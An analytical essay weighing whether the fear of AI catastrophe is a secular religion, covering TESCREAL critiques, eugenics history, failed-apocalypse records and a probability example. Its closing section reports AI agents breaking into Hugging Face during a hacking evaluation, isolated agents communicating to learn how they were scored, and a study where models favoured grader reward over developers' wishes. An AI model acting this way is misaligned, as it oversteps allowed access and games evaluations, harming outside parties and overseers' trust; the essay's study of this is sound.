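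Longtermist calculations do affect how people weigh one disaster against another. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan defends him by pointing out, correctly, that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. However, few governments have cited the chance of reaching other stars as a reason.

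### "A new, secular religion"

In the essay on the acronym, Torres writes that some twentieth-century atheists missed the hope and meaning that religion had given people, so they invented their own religion, with a heaven that people would build. It promises eternal life, and a form of resurrection for those who die too soon. A company called Alcor will freeze their bodies until someone learns how to revive them. Bostrom is an Alcor customer. Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that preserves brains for later uploading and has to kill its customers to do so. In Torres's comparison, AGI takes the place of God, and an AGI that turned on humanity would be a demon, a word Musk has also used.

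Much of this repeats the pattern Robert Geraci found in Kurzweil and Moravec. Ben Goertzel, a believer who popularised the term AGI, noticed the likeness to religion too, and wrote in his *Cosmist Manifesto* that science would achieve "most of the promises of religions". Torres's explanation of the motive has less evidence behind it, because the essay names no atheist who lost his faith, missed it and turned to transhumanism as a result.

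Brennan replies that atheists have sought meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in doing so. If working together for a better world counts as religion, Brennan writes, "I'm all for religion." This answers the charge that a shared purpose makes a religion, but not the comparisons involving cryonics and a machine god.

Gebru focuses more on why the religion appeals to its patrons. In her view, it suits billionaires because they can follow it without giving up their money, believe that they are needed to save humanity, and treat complaints about racial discrimination in their factories as minor by comparison. This is a plausible account of why rich people might like such ideas, and investigators could test it by looking at what donors fund.

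Torres extended the comparison with religious eschatology in *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, published in Truthdig in April 2025. Torres claims that "just about everyone in the Valley" believes digital beings will inevitably replace biological ones within decades, and that many people there think they should. Torres quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who says that people should embrace "succession to AI", and the podcast host Daniel Faggella, who wants humanity to build a "worthy successor". The quotations are real and startling, but they come from a handful of prominent men, and Torres cites no survey to show that nearly everyone shares the first belief. Yudkowsky, for example, is asking governments to prevent the replacement, so he can hardly think it inevitable.

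In the same essay, Torres calls these ideologies an existential threat "no less serious than thermonuclear war" and compares the need to stop them to the need to stop a killer asteroid. The warning has much the same form as a doomer's. It also depends on AI companies being capable of causing something terrible, because otherwise their leaders' beliefs would not be so dangerous.

### The eugenics genealogy

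Gebru and Torres argue that the outlook behind much of the AGI race is, in the words of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first grew out of Francis Galton's work after Darwin. Its supporters encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have children and discouraged or prevented others from doing so, to change the population over many generations. Supporters of the second, which became prominent in the 1990s, hoped that genetic engineering and other technologies could improve people within a single generation.

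Transhumanism connects the two waves of eugenics. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Defenders call the modern version "liberal eugenics" because it would leave the choice to individuals, though Torres doubts it would stay liberal in practice.

Gebru and Torres also find the old prejudices in the present movement. In the 1990s Bostrom wrote on the Extropian mailing list that Black people were "more stupid" than white people. He later apologised for a racial slur in the same message, but Torres says he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Bostrom has also listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. A former effective altruist told Vox that leaders of the movement had tested a scorecard that deducted points from members with an IQ below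 120.

This history is good reason to ask who would decide what counts as an improved human being and whether disabled people would have any place in the result. It is also a reason to distrust anyone who claims to speak for "humanity" while treating some people as inferior. The connection is clearest for transhumanism and much weaker for someone who came to effective altruism through malaria charities. The history also has no bearing on whether engineers could control a machine smarter than they are. Rejecting the danger because of this ancestry would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim false merely because of its origin.

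### The harms of the race

Gebru and Torres want researchers to abandon AGI for "well-defined, well-scoped systems", and they attribute four harms to the race.

The first is that companies build "unscoped" systems, with no defined purpose. Engineers can test a tool for reading X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do anything. The second is the amount of energy and data these systems use. Training sets have become so large that developers may not know what is in them, and Gebru and Torres argue that the environmental damage and the harmful outputs both hurt marginalised groups most.

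Gebru and Torres say companies also evade accountability by describing their products as if they were people, which draws attention away from the workers who make the products usable. Torres notes that a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and that the work left some of them traumatised. The last harm the two describe is that companies co-opt the idea of safety. A company that calls AGI a danger to humanity can present itself as humanity's guardian while it releases unsafe products and gathers power.

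People can accept most of these complaints whatever they think about extinction. The complaint about testing even supports the doomers' case, because if nobody can establish what a general system will do, that is a reason to worry about powerful systems as well as chatbots. The complaint about safety language applies to companies that warn of catastrophe while selling the product. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to shut the race down.

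### One creed or several movements?

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven ideologies as holding all of them. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without caring for transhumanism or space colonies, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the ideologies.

Gebru and Torres concede that people working on AGI may not realise how close they are to TESCREAL communities and that not all of them hold these views, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race anyway. This is possible, because a few founders and funders can set a direction that thousands of employees follow for a salary. Torres also compares the movements to towns that have sprawled into one another until no one can find the borders.

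But Torres is inconsistent about who counts as a "TESCREAList". Early in the essay on the acronym, the term means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, it means anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". By the second definition, a person who reads LessWrong and gives to a charity that effective altruists recommend could qualify without wanting to live forever.

James Hughes, the transhumanist who traces his movement back to religious millennialism, and Eli Sennesh have gone further. They call the label conspiracy thinking and say it hides the progressive wing of each philosophy. The charge of conspiracy thinking seems too strong, since Gebru and Torres describe shared conferences, members and donors, none of which requires a secret plan. The objection about progressives is harder to answer, because a socialist who wants life extension for everyone and a libertarian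 billionaire who wants it for himself would disagree about most of what governments should do.

People who pursue AGI also differ in what they want from it. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An investor could want such systems for purely commercial reasons and have no interest in digital immortality.

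Brennan is less consistent about what the quarrel is about. At one point Brennan says it is a factual dispute, in which people who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years worry about AI and people who don't expect that worry more about climate change. Near the end, Brennan says it is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like", which can't be true if the dispute is also factual. The first account fits the question of how dangerous AI is, and the second fits the question of what people should build if they survive it.

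### Torres's own view of the danger

In June 2023 Torres wrote that the arguments for an AI apocalypse had once seemed somewhat convincing but no longer did, because nobody could plausibly explain how an AGI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had imagined microscopic machines that multiplied in the air, hid in people's blood and killed them all at the same moment. When pressed, doomers could say that a superintelligence would invent technologies beyond human understanding. Torres replied that this was an appeal to magic, and that nobody can say anything sensible about what would happen if magic is allowed.

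In the 2025 bioethics article, Torres was still "quite skeptical" of the doomer position. Torres dismissed as mostly science fiction a much-discussed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superintelligence leads to catastrophe. Adding details to such a story makes it more vivid but less probable, since all of them must come true.

The October 2025 essay on Yudkowsky and Soares is much closer to their view. Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, perhaps the way people destroy ant colonies when they build a road. Torres no longer asks for a detailed account of how it would happen. The remaining doubt is about timing, because Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building such a machine. The dispute is therefore partly technical, and progress in AI could settle it either way.

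Torres also attacks Yudkowsky's forecasting record. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted the singularity for 2021, and he once expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. These failed predictions are a sound reason to distrust his dates, and a better one than any resemblance to a prophet.

Torres is more pessimistic than the doomers about whether a superintelligence could be made safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers could in principle learn how to do it. Torres sees no reason to believe this, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanently guaranteeing the safety of a machine that keeps rewriting itself to building a perpetual motion machine. Torres thinks even a controllable superintelligence would be a disaster, because its makers would use it to replace humanity with posthumans.

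Brennan wrote that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. The October essay confirms this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), calling for "a permanent ban of all efforts to build ASI". People who cite Torres to show that fear of AI is only a religion are therefore citing someone who wants a longer ban than Yudkowsky does. Brennan also asked how anyone could enforce such a ban without threatening military force. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for accepting that threat, but the October essay offers no other way to make every country comply.

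## Does a likeness to religion count against the risk?

The best case for dismissing fear of AI catastrophe because it resembles religion is that most people cannot judge for themselves whether a superhuman machine would destroy humanity. The arguments are long and abstract, and clever people can make almost anything sound convincing. It may be wiser to ask how similar beliefs have turned out and how this one affects the people who hold it.

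Maciej Cegłowski made that case to web developers in Zagreb in October 2016, in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He asked his listeners to imagine strangers in funny robes who come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their arguments seem unanswerable. If you consider only those arguments, which he calls the inside view, you should join them. But on the outside view, you notice the beads, the remote compound and the way they all speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult.

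Cegłowski also made arguments about the machines themselves. He broke the case in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* into six premises: that minds exist, that brains are ordinary matter, that much smarter minds are possible, that computers can still get much faster, that an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed, and that it would keep redesigning itself. He doubted the last one most. A surgeon can't operate on the part of his own brain that is good at surgery, and an artificial mind's abilities might be just as hard to isolate. The AI of 2016 had improved because engineers fed huge amounts of data to fairly simple networks, which had no obvious part for a machine to adjust. He also doubted that intelligence brings power, and gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier.

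Matthew Gray replied for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He wrote that software can copy and rewrite itself in ways a surgeon can't, and that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to catch the cat. This part of the dispute is about engineering and doesn't depend on whether fear of AI resembles religion.

As part of the outside view, Cegłowski called the belief "Religion 2.0" because it lets atheists build a God instead of believing in one, and he counted four ways it offers immortality. He thought the belief made people grandiose. He also objected, as Torres later did, that trillions of future lives could excuse almost any neglect of the present. He remembered the same kind of excuse under communism, when fixing the world always came before making anyone comfortable. These are good reasons to keep such people away from power,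 but weaker reasons to think the machines harmless, because a real danger can still attract grandiose people.

Cegłowski's opening story shows a limit of the outside view. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea sounds apocalyptic, but he calls it a legitimate concern, and the physicists settled it by calculation. He argues that AI is different because the physicists understood nuclear reactions, whereas our understanding of minds is about where chemistry was in the days of alchemy. If he is right, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, and surface clues such as a likeness to religion count for more.

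In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, argues that writers on AGI contradict themselves. In Henry Kissinger's last book, for example, AI leaves leaders unable to trust their best intelligence but also lets machines kill with great precision. Anything follows from a contradiction, he says, so such writers can predict whatever they like. Lindsay also points out that AI companies profit from both hopes and fears about AI, and that the regulations they ask for would hamper smaller rivals.

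His example isn't strictly a contradiction, because a missile can be accurate while a spy's report is false. The point about money is better, but it doesn't apply to doomers who want the companies closed, and neither does Gebru and Torres's complaint about safety language. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. His main reason is that computers cannot exercise human judgment because they "don't give a damn", as the philosopher John Haugeland put it. But a machine that doesn't care about anything might still do a great deal of harm.

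### When the origin of a belief matters

Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to link smoking to cancer. Tobacco companies later used this history against smoking bans elsewhere, though smoking causes cancer regardless of who first noticed it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry presents the story as a plain case of the genetic fallacy in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021).

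A belief isn't false just because its source is unreliable. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the source is wrong much more often than it is right, and such sources are rare.

But the way someone came to a belief can still take away their reason for holding it. Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives the argument two premises: a particular process explains why a person holds a belief, and that process is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to the truth, as when someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin. It follows that the belief is unjustified, though it may happen to be true.

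Boudry's example is the Ouija board. People at a séance rest their fingers on a cup, and it spells out words although nobody feels they are pushing it. Psychologists have found that the sitters push it themselves with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. The cup would spell out messages whether or not ghosts existed, so the messages are not evidence of ghosts.

To debunk the fear of AI in this way, a critic has to show that doomers hold it because of an inherited story or a craving for cosmic importance, and that they would hold it even if the machines were safe. Kahane adds a demanding condition, that a cause unrelated to whether the belief is true must rule out a better one. Some people have speculated that a painful skin disease gave Karl Marx his ideas about alienation. Even if it did, he might later have found good reasons for them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his essay *The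 Genetic Fallacy*, where he separates the original cause of a belief from all the evidence now available for and against it.

Yudkowsky went on expecting a catastrophe after his forecast for 2010 failed, as we would expect if his belief did not track the evidence. But Gray listed five propositions and said he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of them. They include the claims that a machine can grow more powerful without growing kinder, and that self-improving AI could double its abilities in something closer to weeks than years. A fear that came only from a religious need would not depend on how fast software improves. However, Gray might not change his mind as readily as his list implies.

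Gray and Boudry both quote versions of the joke that being paranoid doesn't mean they aren't out to get you. Gray uses it to defend the doomers, but Boudry thinks it is funny because it is absurd. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you stop worrying about the CIA. Boudry thinks a belief's origins become irrelevant only when there is rock-solid independent evidence for it, as there is that smoking causes cancer. Nobody has such strong evidence that AI will cause human extinction, so Boudry's argument is the stronger one, and the origins of the fear should count for something.

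If motives and religious overtones count against the doomers, they should count against their opponents too. An investor in AI companies has a financial motive for thinking them safe. The doomers' opponents can also sound religious, as Farrell noted. Lindsay reports that Peter Thiel, who fears that alarm about AI will lead to global tyranny, has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist.

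### How much the likeness should lower an estimate

A likeness to religion may be only weak evidence against a danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance. Out of 1,000 possible dangers that seem equally plausible, 100 would be real and 900 would be false alarms. If warnings sound religious in 80 per cent of the real cases and 90 per cent of the false ones, there would be religious-sounding warnings about 80 real dangers and 810 false alarms. The chance that a danger with such a warning is real would be 80 out of 890, or about 9 per cent, which is only slightly lower than the original 10 per cent.

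Now suppose that only 30 per cent of warnings about real dangers sound religious, while 90 per cent of false alarms still do. Then 30 of the 840 religious-sounding warnings, or about 3.6 per cent, are about real dangers.

| Real dangers that sound religious | False alarms that sound religious | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10% | About 9% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | About 3.6% |

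The dispute is over how common parallels with religion are in false warnings relative to correct ones. However many parallels with Revelation a critic finds, they count against the risk only if such parallels are much rarer in correct warnings than in false ones.

Steve Rayner, in an abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, suggested that prophecies of doom typically involve a force greater than human beings and a moral demand to reform, and that modern warnings keep these features even when they claim a scientific basis. If nearly every warning of catastrophe resembles prophecy, the resemblance is little help in deciding which ones to believe. Real dangers can also be given a religious reading, as when Hal Lindsey claimed to find nuclear weapons in scripture.

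A critic can reply that the AI story has rarer features, such as a promise of immortality, that warnings about floods and reactors lack. That would justify a lower ratio, at least for people who hold both the hopes and the fears.

Even the harsher figures leave a 3.6 per cent chance of human extinction, which is too alarming to dismiss. The likeness to religion would have to be 111 times as common among false alarms as among real dangers to lower the estimate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Someone whose 10 per cent estimate already allowed for the poor reputation of doomsday predictions should not lower it again for that reason. Gray argues that appearances matter less once you have heard the arguments, just as a stranger's shabby coat matters less once you have talked to him.

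### The record of failed apocalypses

The critics' best evidence for a low ratio is that predictions of the end have always been wrong. Ruby Thelot sets the doomers' scenario beside a list of dates on which people expected the apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a secular list of things that were each supposed to end civilisation before AI was: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) argues that people have often wrongly announced that a godlike being is coming and that their own conduct will decide between heaven on earth and destruction.

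This record is evidence. If a hundred independent warnings had each had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, the odds against all of them failing would be about 38,000 to one. So most past warnings deserved a probability much lower than 10 per cent. But this conclusion is about the average warning, and many of the warnings were based on readings of the Book of Daniel.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs, objects that the record could hardly look any different, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to count the successful prediction. The reply borrows the term "anthropic shadow" for this effect from Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who argue that survivors will tend to underestimate such risks.

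A commenter there was not convinced and offered an analogy. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times, and if it ever lands heads, a blue tile may be painted red. People whose tile is still blue will, on average, have seen too few heads. Even so, their best way to estimate the bias is to count the heads they saw, and the colour of the tile adds nothing. The commenter argued that our being alive likewise adds nothing to what we know about past disasters. Another participant answered that a person can look at a red tile but nobody can observe their own extinction, and the two did not agree.

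The survivorship objection covers only disasters that leave no witnesses, so it helps doomers less than it seems to, whoever is right about the tiles. If Christ had returned in the nineteenth century, as the followers of the preacher William Miller expected, people would have noticed. Near misses also leave evidence, and another commenter pointed out that scientists know of few occasions when an asteroid or volcano nearly wiped out humanity.

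A bigger problem for the critics is that nobody agrees on which past predictions to count. A commenter on *The AI messiah* compared AI to the arrival of Europeans in Mexico. Many peoples have faced sudden invasion by an enemy with better technology and a growing economy, and the Aztecs' world did end. Briggs answered that he meant only predictions of a godlike being who brings either paradise or ruin. AI catastrophe looks very unlikely in his category but almost ordinary in the commenter's. Gray would use neither category. He wrote that many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly thought they could fly, and that anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason, without looking at the physics, would have lost.

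At least one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum ranks climate change above AI as a threat, based on the two fields' track records. The writer argues that climate scientists have earned belief because their models predicted the warming that followed, while AI researchers have a history of broken promises. One example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992. The writer also argues that AI researchers' predictions resemble evangelical ones, because both expect a sudden break in history.

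The evidence behind climate predictions and AI predictions does differ, and that difference is a better argument than the resemblance to religion. But the successful climate predictions were about temperature. Most climate scientists don't predict human extinction, so their record can't show that such a prediction would be reliable. The broken promises in AI were mostly about machines that arrived later than predicted, and that record is now mixed, because in 2016 a program beat one of the world's best Go players sooner than many experts expected. A fair comparison would set the predictions of warming, which can be checked against measurements, beside smaller predictions about AI that people can also check already.

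### Millennial thinking about real threats

James Hughes, a historian of transhumanism's religious roots, treats millennialism as a source of bias in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His approach lets us take the likeness to religion seriously without dismissing the danger. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, notes that Hughes was a director of the World Transhumanist Association at the time, so he was partly warning fellow transhumanists.

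Hughes describes four errors: being too hopeful about the future, being too gloomy about it, thinking that nothing anyone does will matter, and thinking that one person or group has a unique mission to save the world. He adds that any of these attitudes can sometimes be correct. Fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was "entirely warranted", and humanity would be helpless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars.

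Hughes's examples show that the bias can make people fear a threat too much or too little. After the September 2001 attacks, apocalyptic fears of bioterrorism arguably led the American government to neglect more likely threats such as pandemic flu. But Hughes also suggested that governments had too little apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues, and Covid-19 proved him right twelve years later.

The millennium bug further complicates the track record. In the late 1990s, experts warned that old software would mistake the year 2000 for 1900 and shut down power plants and air traffic control. Some Christians took it as a sign of the end, and other people bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and then almost nothing happened. Many analysts think the repairs prevented serious failures, though others dispute how much of the spending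 was necessary. A list of failed apocalypses would count this as a false alarm, even if the warnings led to the repairs that prevented a disaster.

Hughes considers a form of millennialism dangerous if its believers give up on ordinary politics. Doomers who lobby for treaties do fairly well by that standard, while those who trust only their own laboratory do badly. He also warns that people who cast particular scientists or companies as villains in a cosmic drama may turn to violence, as the Unabomber did. The possibility of violence is a reason to watch the movement closely, however AI turns out.

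### Who holds the fear

If the fear came only from the TESCREAL ideologies, people outside them should not share it. Geoffrey Hinton shares it, and Timnit Gebru herself says he never belonged to them. But Hinton had some connection to the debate before his public warnings of 2023. In January 2017, Gray listed him among respected researchers whose names Gray thought made the concern look credible.

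Fear of AI catastrophe also appears far outside Silicon Valley. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of Americans surveyed were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

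These examples show that the fear has spread well beyond the movements its critics blame for it, but not that different people reached it independently. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good and reached China from the English-speaking world. A party that likes to control technology also has its own reasons to call technology dangerous. Many of the Americans in the poll probably got their ideas from films, news reports or Hinton, and being somewhat concerned is much weaker than expecting to die.

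Critics could even cite Qiushi as support, because Hughes finds millennial movements in Buddhist China and a secular version in Marxism. But if every culture has an apocalyptic tradition, it is harder to argue that this fear comes from Christianity, and harder to imagine anyone with the fear who would count as evidence against the theory. Hinton is the most useful case of the three, since he understands the machines and would have had an easier retirement without the fear. However, his expertise is more in how the machines work than in how a civilisation might end.

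### What experiments can reach

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". In June 2026 Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the line but left out "given our current technology", which made a remark about 2016 sound permanent. Gray had admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem".

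Researchers can now test some of them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

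In the same month as the break-in, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of one OpenAI model from successive stages of training and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. In this controlled comparison, which could have come out the other way, the later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

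Both findings support an old worry of the doomers, that a system trained to score well may pursue the score at the expense of what its makers intended. They also count against the idea that the whole subject is speculation. But both concern misbehaviour, and extinction would take a great deal more. The agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, and people found out what they had done. The model in the experiment had not gone through safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs it acted on. Nobody has shown that a machine could overpower humanity, or that better training won't correct these faults before one can. Researchers can't test extinction itself, because nobody would survive an experiment that caused it. As Brennan says of the wider quarrel, much of the disagreement is factual, but some of the facts are not yet available.

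Critics can also object that METR and Apollo Research grew out of the AI-safety community, so their investigators already expected to find dangerous behaviour. This is a fair use of genetic reasoning, because people who expect scheming may see it in ambiguous records. The objection casts little doubt on the break-in, which happened to an outside company, but more on METR's account of what the agents were trying to do. Researchers with no ties to that community could check that account if OpenAI gave them the same records.
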